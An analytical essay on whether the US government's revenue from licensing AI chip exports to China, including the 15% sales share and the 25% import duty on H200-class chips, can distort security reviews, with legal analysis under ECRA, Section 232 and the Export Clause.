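# Whether governments that earn revenue from licensing AI compute can still oversee it

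## What does it mean for a government to earn money from licensing AI compute?

The United States government decides which foreign companies may buy the most capable American AI chips. Since January 2026 it has also charged a 25% duty on certain chips that pass through the country on their way to approved buyers in China. Officials review these sales to stop the dangerous ones, and the government collects the duty only on sales they approve.

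The US government both assesses the security risk of chip sales to Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and stands to earn money from them. The Pentagon lists Tencent among companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 150,000 advanced AI chips to Tencent, according to licence data reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). An official who handles such an application has to estimate what Tencent would do with the chips, who else might use them and how much the Chinese military would gain. The government earns a quarter of the chips' value if the official approves the licence and the chips ship, and nothing if the official refuses. If each chip were worth an illustrative $20,000, the Tencent approvals would bring in $750 million. The official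 gets none of this money and may never think about it, but the official's superiors can take it into account.

This does not show that money swayed the decision. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the government approved just over 879,000, about a quarter. Of those, 272,000 were for four companies on the Pentagon's list: Tencent, the e-commerce group Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this cast doubt on whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that applicants must meet significant extra security requirements before it will consider a sale case by case, and that it otherwise presumes denial. Very few of the chips had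 shipped by July 2026, and Nvidia, the largest seller, says it has since stopped sending them, so the approvals have probably earned the government little so far.

### What compute is and why governments control it

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, as well as rented computing time on those chips. The China sales mostly involve Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Training a leading model takes large clusters of such chips, and a few American designers lead the market, as *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip smuggling, notes.

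Regulators like compute because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the usual reasons, which are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and model capabilities are not. A data centre full of chips is hard to hide because it takes up space and draws a great deal of power. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset can pass it on. Officials can also measure compute. American rules use "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with.

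It also helps that there are so few suppliers, because governments have fewer places to watch. A handful of firms control chip design, fabrication and the equipment that fabrication needs, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, treats this concentration as an asset that they should preserve. Installed chips are nearly as concentrated. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

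The United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November 2026, gives the official reasons. The bureau, known as BIS, is the Commerce Department agency that licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. It fears that hostile states could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and to run cyber-espionage and disinformation campaigns. (Following an executive order, the rule has "super intelligence" wherever one would expect "artificial intelligence".)

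Once a chip has left the country, the government has little control over it. Prosecutors allege that a California server business used false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. The government therefore has the most control when it decides whether to grant a license, and a bias in that decision would be hard to correct afterwards.

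### Export licences and access licences

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named foreign buyer. BIS issues these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *Administration of export controls*, the part of the U.S. Code that contains the licensing provisions, directs the Commerce Secretary to involve other agencies in decisions. The law names the Defense, State and Energy Departments among the agencies the president should rely on. Congress also said that officials should generally decide on applications within 30 days.

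Gresser (2025), in *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds*, counts 37,943 decisions in the 2023 fiscal year, about 100 a day, by an agency of some 600 people. That is quick for the judgement involved. According to Gresser, a former US trade official, each decision requires officials to understand the technology, guess whether a refusal would slow an adversary down or push it to build its own version, and weigh what lost sales would do to American research. They rarely have all the information they want. With evidence this thin, two careful officials can reach opposite answers in good faith, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether revenue had influenced a decision.

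How much room officials have depends on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, defended the change in a bureau statement, saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

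The easier standard comes with conditions. A seller must certify, among other things, that:

- the exports will not delay orders from American customers;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave.

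If an application includes neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export, BIS reverts to a presumption of denial. BIS also bars the laboratory from holding a financial interest in any party to the transaction, on the theory that a tester with no stake gives a more credible result. That theory is sensible and could also apply to the government.

BIS expected the new standard to bring in about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Officials previously had to justify only approvals, but now they must justify refusals too, which makes it easier for outside pressure, financial or otherwise, to influence their decisions.

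An access licence is permission to give a customer the use of computing power, for example through a data centre, without handing over the chips. Such licences are needed because a company that cannot buy H200s may still be able to rent time on somebody else's. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is around 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers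 may also need a licence later if it starts serving Chinese ones. Compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, is exempt.

The two licences differ in revenue as well as security. Once a chip has left the country, the government cannot take it back and can collect on it only once. Access has to be supplied continuously, so a government can withdraw it, but a government that charged for access would lose a steady income by doing so.

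The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury manages the government's finances, so it already helps write both financial and licensing policy. In this case, the two bodies tightened the controls.

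### Two kinds of oversight

Oversight here means judging whether exporting a given quantity of chips to a given buyer would add to a military or security threat, and judging AI systems themselves, whoever built them and wherever they run. In July 2026, for example, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department, tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed American models did so in six or seven.

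Export law is now also used for this second job. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order was reportedly a response to the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, which would make it an export control based on a judgement about AI systems.

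The two jobs also depend on each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were doing something harmless, they could be confident that nobody was secretly developing a dangerous system. Every large sale to a place inspectors cannot go makes that accounting harder.

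### The forms the money can take

A user fee is a charge meant to cover the cost of a service the government provides to the payer, such as issuing a passport. In ECRA, Congress prohibited any fee for submitting, processing or considering a BIS licence application. For arms exports, however, the U.S. Code requires brokers who arrange deals in foreign weapons to register with the government and pay a registration fee, whether or not any particular deal is approved.

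A government can take a share of the licensed company's sales. Gordon (2025) reports in *U.S.-China chip war* that Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their China sales in exchange for export licences. The licences covered weaker chips that the two companies had made for the Chinese market. Lawmakers from both parties objected. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the deal signalled that American security principles "are negotiable for the right fee".

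A tariff is a tax on imports and ordinarily has nothing to do with licensing, since importers pay it whatever the goods are for. The 25% duty is unusual. President Trump announced it in December 2025 as a cut for the government from H200 sales to China, according to JD Supra. He imposed it in January 2026 through a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). Chips for American data centres, research, startups and consumer products are exempt, so the duty falls mostly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries.

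With a required investment, the government makes a company spend money on something the government favours, such as a factory, and takes no cash itself. The closest measure in chip policy is a milder one, the proclamation's plan for a later "tariff offset" that would lower duties for companies that invest in American chip production. Such investments are hard to assess because the government's return comes as jobs and political credit, which the budget doesn't record.

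A government can also take shares in a company. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it. Gresser describes the share as a right to take part in decisions about investment and personnel, and complains that it makes the government a competitor of other steelmakers. An ordinary stake would also pay dividends. These would not depend on any single licence, but any approval that raised the company's profits would make the government's shares worth more.

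### Three questions to ask of any payment

How much a payment could distort a decision is easier to judge from who keeps the money, what triggers payment, and who sets the amount and terms than from what the payment is called.

Which officials have a stake in licensing revenue depends on where the money goes. If the licensing agency keeps it, the agency's salaries may come to depend on the companies it reviews. If it goes into the general budget, the reviewers' pay doesn't depend on it, but the politicians who appoint and direct them have an interest in keeping the revenue.

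What triggers a payment matters most for an individual licensing decision. A payment due on application is the same whether the government approves or refuses, but the government receives a success-based payment only if it approves. Some success-based payments are due at approval and others only when goods ship or revenue arrives, so a government can approve a lot and still collect little, as with the H200.

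A legislature can fix the amount and terms of payment in advance for everyone, or officials can negotiate them with one company at a time. When officials negotiate, they can bargain over the price and the safety conditions together.

A statute might set a $5,000 application fee that every applicant pays on filing and the agency keeps. The agency receives the same amount whether it approves or refuses an application, so the fee gives it no direct reason to approve. But the fee does give it a reason to want more applications, and if fees cover much of its budget, it may be reluctant to gain a reputation for being slow or strict.

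Under the 2025 model, a share of sales goes to the government as a whole, so the reviewers' own budget does not depend on their decisions. But the government loses all of the money if it refuses a licence and some of it if it refuses in part. A cap on quantities reduces its income along with the seller's, so it has a financial interest in the licence conditions as well as in whether to grant the licence. The terms were negotiated privately, and officials soon considered extending the arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" Gresser points out that a financial interest of this kind can also push towards refusal. A government that collects from one company has a reason to ask others for the same, and it can hold back a licence for a safe product until the seller agrees to pay.

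## How does the United States charge for AI chips sold to China, and is the charge legal?

Nvidia never paid the 15% on the small number of H20 chips it shipped. It appeared to have agreed to pay when the deal covering the chip was made in August 2025, but its general counsel, Timothy Teter, gave a different account under oath on 2 December 2026, when two House committees questioned him about how the company handles export controls. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes him as saying that the administration "expressed an intent or expectation" of payment, and that Nvidia refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing".

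Teter's account of the negotiations may favor Nvidia, because a company lawyer has good reason to deny that the company agreed to an unlawful payment. Whether Nvidia paid is a simpler question, and Teter could be prosecuted for lying about it. He spoke only for Nvidia, which leaves open whether AMD paid anything. *THE AGENDA* (Bardella, 2026), a commentary on the transcript, adds that Nvidia had disclosed the government's expectation in its securities filings.

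The testimony also gives evidence of the motive for the charge. Teter recalled that President Trump "was casting around" and asked how an extra fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would affect Nvidia's business. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, explained the commercial effects. By Teter's account, nobody tied any of these rates to the cost of reviewing a licence or the risk of a sale. Bardella reports that, according to Teter, the stated reason for charging on the more powerful H200 was to bring more money to the Treasury. Trump had been just as open about the H20, saying Huang should "pay us as a country something", as quoted in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026). Dong, a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, makes the fullest case against the charge.

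Officials have given both security and financial reasons for the H200 policy, which Trump announced on 8 December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives national security as the aim of the sales and doesn't mention money. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as also saying that the policy would "benefit American taxpayers".

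Trump did not say what the 25% was a percentage of, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a legal analysis by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. He promised "the same approach" for AMD, Intel and others. The White House then explained that the chips would come to the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan to China, and that the government would collect its 25% as an import tariff.

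This dealt with Teter's objection that there was no law behind the charge. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and an importer who owes a tariff cannot decline to pay it, as Nvidia had with the 15%. The Commerce Department had been investigating chip imports under Section 232 since April 2025, but the Commerce Secretary did not send Trump the report until 22 December, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25%. BIS announced its licensing rule on 13 January 2026, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002 on the 14th, and both took effect on the 15th.

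### One consignment, from Taiwan to China

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes the chips in Taiwan. If Nvidia applied for a licence to send them directly to China, officials would start from a presumption of denial. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore has a much better chance of getting a licence if it first ships the chips to the United States and then exports them to China.

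The importer declares the chips' value at the American border and pays 25% of it as duty. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they send abroad again, a refund known as drawback, but the Federal Register text of the proclamation rules it out for this duty. Importers can also normally avoid duty by holding goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory, and shipping them on from there. BIS appears to have closed that route too by requiring testing inside the customs territory. That requirement is in the licensing rule, which does not mention the 25% duty.

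Next, a private American laboratory picks and tests a sample of the chips. It checks that their processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than Nvidia stated in its application, so that nobody can ship a stronger chip as an H200. Nvidia forwards the laboratory's certificate to BIS and exports the chips to the buyer named in the licence.

In the rule, BIS explains why the laboratory has to be independent but not why it has to work in the United States. Security may be a reason, since American officials can supervise a laboratory more easily at home, and chips are harder to swap if they leave for China straight after testing. But a trusted laboratory in Taiwan could run the same tests, and the Congressional Research Service cites press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the American review exists so the government can collect the 25%.

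The government receives the duty when the chips arrive in the United States, before the laboratory tests them and before they leave for China. If the buyer then backs out, the seller cannot get a refund by sending the chips elsewhere. Strictly speaking, importing the chips triggers the payment, not approval of the licence. In practice, the duty is a success-based payment with a short delay, because no seller would pay a quarter of the chips' value to bring them in for testing unless it had a licence or was confident of getting one.

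### What the seller has to promise

The Bureau of Industry and Security set more conditions than the supply guarantees, customer screening and laboratory test already described. To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller also has to:

- certify that the chips are not for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons;
- certify that making the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
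- list the intended remote users who are in, or have parent companies in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
- describe the buyer's physical security;
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that it will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

BIS caps the amount of a chip that can go to China at half the total processing performance of all the units American customers have received since its launch. If American customers have received a million H200s, the seller can send China 500,000, plus one more for every two further chips sold in the United States. BIS describes the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capability and supply from overtaking America's. The limit does that only chip by chip, since the H200 and AMD's MI325X each have their own. It also isn't based on an estimate of how much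 compute would be dangerous in Chinese hands, so a chip that sells very well in the United States can go to China in very large numbers.

Most of the conditions apply after the chips have shipped. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the seller's certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. According to Bardella, Teter testified that Nvidia had not checked any H200s inside China after shipment. Few of the chips had shipped, so there was little to check.

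BIS doesn't say who pays the laboratory, only that the laboratory may not benefit from the export except through its testing fee. The exporter almost certainly pays, because it names the laboratory, receives its certificate and cannot ship without it. The laboratory earns the same fee whether chips pass or fail, but a reputation for failing chips may keep it from being hired again. BIS's one strong remedy is to disqualify a laboratory, which it can do at any time and for any reason. An exporter that used that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

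### Which chips pay the duty

The proclamation's duty applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges. The first, which includes the H200, is a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which includes the MI325X, is a total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100 with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The duty also applies to products that contain these chips, such as servers.

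The exemptions for domestic use cover data centres, research, startups, consumer products, repairs and replacements, civil industrial uses such as factory robots, and the public sector. They also cover any other use that the Commerce Secretary decides will strengthen the American technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing.

White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* summarises the result as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States". That is nearly right, but the annex to the proclamation limits the data centre exemption to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company that imported H200s for a 40-megawatt commercial data centre would therefore seem to owe the duty, unless the Secretary exempted it or another category fitted. The government's legal case is stronger if somebody in the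 United States might have to pay.

The duty also does not cover every chip that BIS will consider licensing. BIS will consider a chip with a performance of 18,000 case by case if it meets the other conditions, but that chip falls between the two taxed ranges and would go to China duty-free. The duty closely fits the two products in Trump's deal but fits the wider licensing policy less well.

### What 10,000 chips would bring in

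At the $20,000 per chip assumed earlier, the consignment of 10,000 chips is worth $200 million, and the 25% duty on it is $50 million. For 20,000 chips, the duty would be $100 million. At the same price, the duty on all the chips approved by May 2026 would be about $4.4 billion, though Huamani and Rugaber (2026) caution in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that approvals do not necessarily mean completed sales.

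The $50 million assumes that the importer declares the full sale price at the border. The government's share may be less than 25% of that price, because the proclamation sets the duty as a percentage of the imported goods' value, which may be lower than what the Chinese buyer eventually pays. If the importer could properly declare $12,000 per chip, the government would get $30 million, which is 15% of the sale price and the same rate as in the failed H20 deal.

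Bargaining determines who bears the cost. Nvidia acknowledged that it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the 15% to H20 customers. Dong expects Chinese buyers would accept a surcharge of 15% or 25% to get chips this good. If they do, the duty costs Nvidia little and gives the company even less reason to object.

### Is the duty a licence fee?

ECRA bars fees "in connection with" a licence application, and the dispute is over what that phrase covers. No court appears to have interpreted the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it is hard to predict how broadly a judge would read it.

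The opponents' best argument is that the proclamation and the BIS rule are parts of one deal. Trump announced the sales and the 25% charge together, and the two measures came a day apart. They cover the same leading products, and the seller owes the duty because it must follow the route BIS prescribes. On this view, "in connection with" covers a charge under a different statute if the charge is tied to the licence. Dong argues that the government merely moved collection from the licensing office to customs.

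Supporters of the charge can reply that the overlap is incomplete. A company that made the same chips in Arizona and exported them to China would need a licence but pay no duty, while some importers might pay the duty without wanting to export anything. The government could also rely on the exact words of the ban, which cover submitting, processing and considering an application. An applicant pays nothing for any of these steps, and a refused applicant never pays at all. But to accept this literal reading, a court would have to believe that Congress wanted to forbid a $100 filing fee and allow a $50 million charge for approval.

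The answer may depend on why Congress banned fees. One plausible reason is to keep exporting cheap, so that a company doesn't have to pay to find out whether it may sell a product abroad. If that was the only purpose, Nvidia's willingness to pay would matter, because the company would rather lose a quarter of the price than the whole sale. Congress may also have wanted to prevent revenue from influencing security decisions. In that case the seller's consent is irrelevant, because the public bears the risk of a bad decision. The Congressional Research Service leaves open whether the ban already settles how far officials may consider revenue. It suggests that Congress could pass legislation if the ban does not settle this, an option discussed in a later section.

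Congress is less strict about charges on the arms trade. It lets the State Department charge arms brokers a registration fee, but brokers owe that fee whatever happens to their deals. Congress may have been stricter about goods with civilian uses because the applicants are mostly ordinary manufacturers rather than specialist arms dealers. It would be odd if the stricter law allowed a charge on successful applicants that grows with the size of the sale.

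### Does Section 232 cover it?

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. Both sides accept that the adjustment can be a charge. The Supreme Court allowed licence fees on imports under this law in 1976. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held that a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does. The two sides dispute whether this tariff adjusts imports in any real sense.

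The Secretary found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, which leaves it dependent on foreign suppliers. A tariff could reduce that dependence by making foreign chips more expensive for American buyers, but this one exempts nearly all of those buyers. It falls instead on chips that no American will use and that enter the country only because BIS requires it. The objection, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, is that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The deal also came before the finding that is supposed to justify it, which supports the critics' case. As of March 2026 the Commerce Department did not appear to have published the Secretary's report, so outsiders could not check whether it discussed chips bound for China.

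The government's strongest answer is in the proclamation. Besides the general finding on dependence, the Secretary found that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not help build up the American technology supply chain. Chips bound for China do not do this, so the tariff does fall on the imports that the finding describes. Supporters can add that a seller could avoid the duty by making the chips in the United States, as the law is meant to encourage. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some latitude under tariff statutes, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, may have made courts less willing to do so.

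This answer shows that the tariff fits the words of the finding, but it leaves the threat unexplained. Testing chips briefly in an American laboratory does not make the country more dependent on Taiwan, and if it did, BIS could remove the danger by letting the chips be tested in Taiwan. The tariff and the testing requirement make sense together as a way to raise money, but it is harder to see how they protect the United States from imports.

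### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution's Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." If a court found that the charge broke ECRA or went beyond Section 232, Congress could amend either law to allow it. If a court found that the charge was an export tax, Congress could not authorize it, because Congress cannot waive the Export Clause.

The government can point out that it collects the duty when the chips arrive, and that the Supreme Court allows general taxes that happen to affect exporters. The Court once upheld a tax on a company's whole net income even though the company mostly exported goods. But it has also struck down taxes that affected exports indirectly, including taxes on bills of lading (the shipping documents for cargo) and on insurance for export voyages, because it considered both part of the process of exporting. Importing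 a chip for a test that the government requires before export seems at least as closely tied to exporting as insuring the voyage. The duty also seems to fall on chips because they are intended for export, which the Court has treated as the mark of a forbidden tax.

The change from 15% to 25% made this problem worse. H20s went to China from Taiwan, so the government could argue that they were not exported "from any State" and that the clause did not apply. Some cases support that reading, though the Supreme Court has not settled it. Routing the H200 through the United States gave the government a legal way to collect its share, but it also made the chips American exports.

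A charge on exports can be legal if it is a user fee, which courts define as payment for a service or benefit the government provides. Courts consider whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the goods and whether it roughly matches the payer's use of the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on cargo value, which was a poor measure of how much an exporter used the ports.

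The chip duty does badly on both points. Suppose ten officials each spend a full month reviewing an application for 10,000 chips, and each costs the government $15,000. The review costs $150,000, while the duty is $50 million, more than 300 times as much. If the seller doubles the shipment, the duty doubles to $100 million, but the review costs about the same. The government also cannot say that the duty recovers the cost of testing, because a private laboratory does the testing and earns its own fee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does not appear to have claimed that the duty is a user fee.

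It has a good reason not to. If the duty pays for licensing services, it starts to look like the fee that ECRA forbids. If it is a tax, ECRA's ban on fees is less of an obstacle, but the Export Clause applies fully. Critics face a milder version of this problem, since Dong calls the charge a fee when discussing ECRA and a tax when discussing the Constitution. These labels conflict less than they seem to, because ECRA may use "fee" for any charge attached to an application, and courts in constitutional cases look at how a charge works in practice and pay little attention to its label.

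On balance the critics have the stronger argument, especially on the Export Clause, where the duty's practical effect matters most. They could still lose, because the duty does apply at import, its text covers some domestic buyers, and judges are often reluctant to interfere with measures that a president justifies by national security.

### Why few parties are likely to sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant's action caused and that a ruling could repair. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest injury because they pay the duty, but if a court struck it down, the government could refuse the licences. On the assumed consignment, Nvidia would be risking $200 million in sales to save $50 million, and suing an administration whose permission it needs for every later sale. The Chinese buyers could claim that the duty raises the prices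 they pay, but they would rather have the chips than a refund.

Dong argues that many others could sue. If Trump granted the licences because of the payments, then anyone whom the licences harm can blame the payments. Her list includes:

- Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which now face competition from the H200;
- cloud providers such as Amazon and Oracle, which could lose Chinese customers who rent chips from them;
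- AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese rivals would get better hardware;
- American chip buyers, who may wait longer or pay more for their own orders.

These parties have a harder case than Dong allows. Their harm comes from the chips going to China. If a court struck down only the duty, the licences would remain, China would get the chips more cheaply, and the plaintiffs would be worse off. To benefit, they would have to persuade the court that striking down the payments also invalidates the licences. Few chips have been delivered so far, so it is also hard to prove that anyone has lost a sale or waited for an order. Many of the companies on the list have reason not to sue, since they buy Nvidia's chips or need the administration's goodwill.

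American states may be better placed to sue, because the duty itself could reduce their tax revenue. Most states tax a company on its net income multiplied by the share of its sales made in the state. If Nvidia absorbed the $50 million, a state with an 8% tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose 0.08 × $50 million × 0.1 = $400,000. If the Chinese buyers bore the whole duty, the state would lose nothing. The Supreme Court has accepted a loss of specific tax revenue as an injury. A state also doesn't need an export licence, so it has less to fear from the Commerce Department.

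Even a plaintiff with standing would face another obstacle, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. Dong points out that a court can still step in if an agency "plainly acts in excess of its delegated powers" and breaks a specific and mandatory prohibition, and that constitutional claims remain available. A plaintiff relying on the fee ban would therefore have to show that the government had plainly broken it, and with no earlier rulings, the government could argue that the meaning of "in connection with" is debatable. A constitutional claim would not have to meet that standard, which is another reason the Export Clause is the more promising ground.

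In the one reported lawsuit, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department. They argue that ECRA bars payments for export licences, but they asked the court only for access to company records, so even a win would not decide whether the charge is lawful. No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026. Teter's testimony has meanwhile answered part of what the shareholders wanted to know. As Nvidia's general counsel, he thought the H20 payment had no legal basis, and Nvidia did not make it.

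## How could licence revenue change a safety decision?

The duty could make officials more willing to approve a dangerous sale even if it is lawful, or have no effect on their decisions even if it is unlawful. A simple decision rule helps show where revenue can affect the outcome.

### When revenue changes the answer

Suppose the government approves a licence when

B + w × R > H

B is the sale's benefit to the country apart from the payment, such as funding for American research. H is the expected harm, or the damage the sale could do multiplied by the chance of that damage. R is the revenue, and w is the weight the decision-maker gives it. If w is 0.4, the decision-maker will accept 40 cents of expected harm for each dollar of revenue. B, H and R are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

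If a sale has a benefit of 100, an expected harm of 120 and revenue of 50, a government that ignores revenue refuses it because the harm exceeds the benefit. A government that gives revenue a weight of w approves the sale when 100 + 50w is more than 120, or when w is above 0.4. In general, for a sale with benefit B, expected harm H and revenue R, w has to be larger than (H − B) / R for the government to approve it.

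Revenue changes the decision only in close cases. At a weight of 0.5, revenue of 50 adds 25 to the left side, which turns a refusal into an approval only if the harm is between 100 and 125. If the harm were 200, the weight would have to be above 2, meaning the government valued a dollar of its own income above two dollars of harm. If the harm were 90, the government would approve the sale even without the revenue. The damage therefore depends on how many applications are close. In export licensing there may be many, because officials have little evidence of what a sale will lead to. An official who estimates the harm at 120 could often defend an estimate of 99 just as well, and at 99 the sale would be approved without anyone mentioning money.

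A charge that grows with volume helps large buyers most. Suppose a second buyer wants ten times as many chips, and the benefit and harm both grow tenfold, to 1,000 and 1,200. With a flat charge of 50, the government would need to put a weight above 4 on revenue to approve the sale. With a charge on volume, like the 25% duty, revenue rises to 500 and the necessary weight stays at 0.4. Wrongly approving large buyers also does the most harm. Leaders are more likely to notice a large sum, which may lead them to give revenue more weight. However, harm can grow faster than the order, since a buyer with enough chips can train a leading model.

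Officials can also decide how many chips can be sold, and revenue can affect that number even when some sales are clearly justified. Suppose each thousand chips brings a benefit of 10, while the first thousand does harm of 1, the second 2, and so on. A government that ignores revenue stops at 10,000 chips. If each thousand also brings revenue of 5, and the government gives revenue a weight of 0.4, it counts a gain of 12 per thousand and stops at 12,000.

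Research on trade policy gives some evidence of how large such a weight might be. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, model politicians who care about both campaign contributions and voters' welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted that model to American trade protection in 1983 and estimated that welfare counted 50 to 88 times as much as contributions, which implies a weight on money of between 0.011 and 0.02. At 0.02, revenue of 50 would add only 1 to the case for a sale, far too little to change the decision in the example. But the duty funds government rather than campaigns, and a politician can openly defend public revenue as a gain for taxpayers, so it could carry a much higher weight.

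### Six routes from the payment to the decision

An agency funded by fees has a reason to please the companies that pay them. *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, raises the issue of whether an agency appears to favour a business over the public because of its fees. Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* reports similar criticism of agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, that have come to rely more on fees. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quotes former National Security Council official Peter Harrell as saying the 15% deal "creates perverse budgetary incentives for US agencies to issue licenses". That concern applies to an agency that keeps the money, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not.

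If licence revenue influences decisions in this way, we would expect agencies to become more lenient as fees make up more of their budgets, especially where a few companies pay most of the fees. We would also expect the leniency to fade if the legislature replaced fees with ordinary funding.

Political leaders may want the income even if the licensing agency never receives it. DeMuth and Greve (2016), who study how American agencies finance themselves, write that some have become "profit centers" for the rest of the executive branch and for Congress. President Trump negotiated the rate for Nvidia's H200 chip himself. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Jensen Huang's testimony that Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15% and Trump settled on 25%. Huang added that Nvidia would comply if the government asked for the same 25% on its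 stronger Blackwell chips.

Leaders who want licence revenue can press the officials who decide on licences. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The reported pressure could reflect a desire for revenue or a sincere belief that the sales helped the United States.

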